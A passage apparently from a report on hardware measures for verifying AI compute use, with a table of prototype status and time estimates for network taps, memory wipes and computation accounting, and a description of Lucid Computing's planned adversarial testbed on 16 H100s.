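Most of the parts have precedents outside AI. Stock exchanges use network taps that record and time-stamp traffic at high speed, and the German exchange has installed dozens. A university team has built a device that rewrites packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Researchers have attached current probes to single H200s to identify what the chips were running, and Amodo Design has a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a server tray. The table covers the measures that would rule out hidden work.

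| Measure | Built so far | Still missing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for outside traffic | Python simulation at 39 megabits per second | A hardware version | A few months for a small team to build a demonstration |
| Taps on copper links | Nothing | Help from manufacturers | At least a year before manufacturing |
| Suppression of stray signals | Paper design | A prototype | None given |
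| Memory wipes | Raspberry Pi demonstration and speed tests on an H200 server | A complete wipe of an AI server | None given |
| Accounting for time or memory | Unpublished work | A robust demonstration | A few months to a first prototype of the memory version |
| Sealed evaluation facility | Paper design | A prototype | None given |

These estimates are mostly for demonstrations, which are much easier to build than systems that can withstand a hostile state. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers what governments could install securely with a year's notice. It expresses confidence in bandwidth limits, describes accounting for computation or memory as probably practical, and suggests that memory wipes may not be. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years for rules on data-centre computation seems more realistic for a complete system.

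Very few of these methods have faced an independent attacker. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed intended for such attacks. The company is equipping two servers (16 H100s in total) at a government-funded research institute, which will keep using them for its normal work. An added control board will start before the rest of the server and sign its power readings, a special network card will monitor and restrict traffic, and the chips will report which model they have loaded. Another computer will compare this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs.

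The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The system's targets include estimating computation from power readings to within 10 per cent and detecting traffic above an approved level. Estimates with a 10 per cent error could not account for 95 per cent of a site's computation, but they would be a useful start.

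Lucid Computing plans to finish in 18 months. It reports that Amodo Design's review of the field rates the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Attack testing of recomputation had not started. Lucid says that its system will not be strong enough for a treaty, and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.
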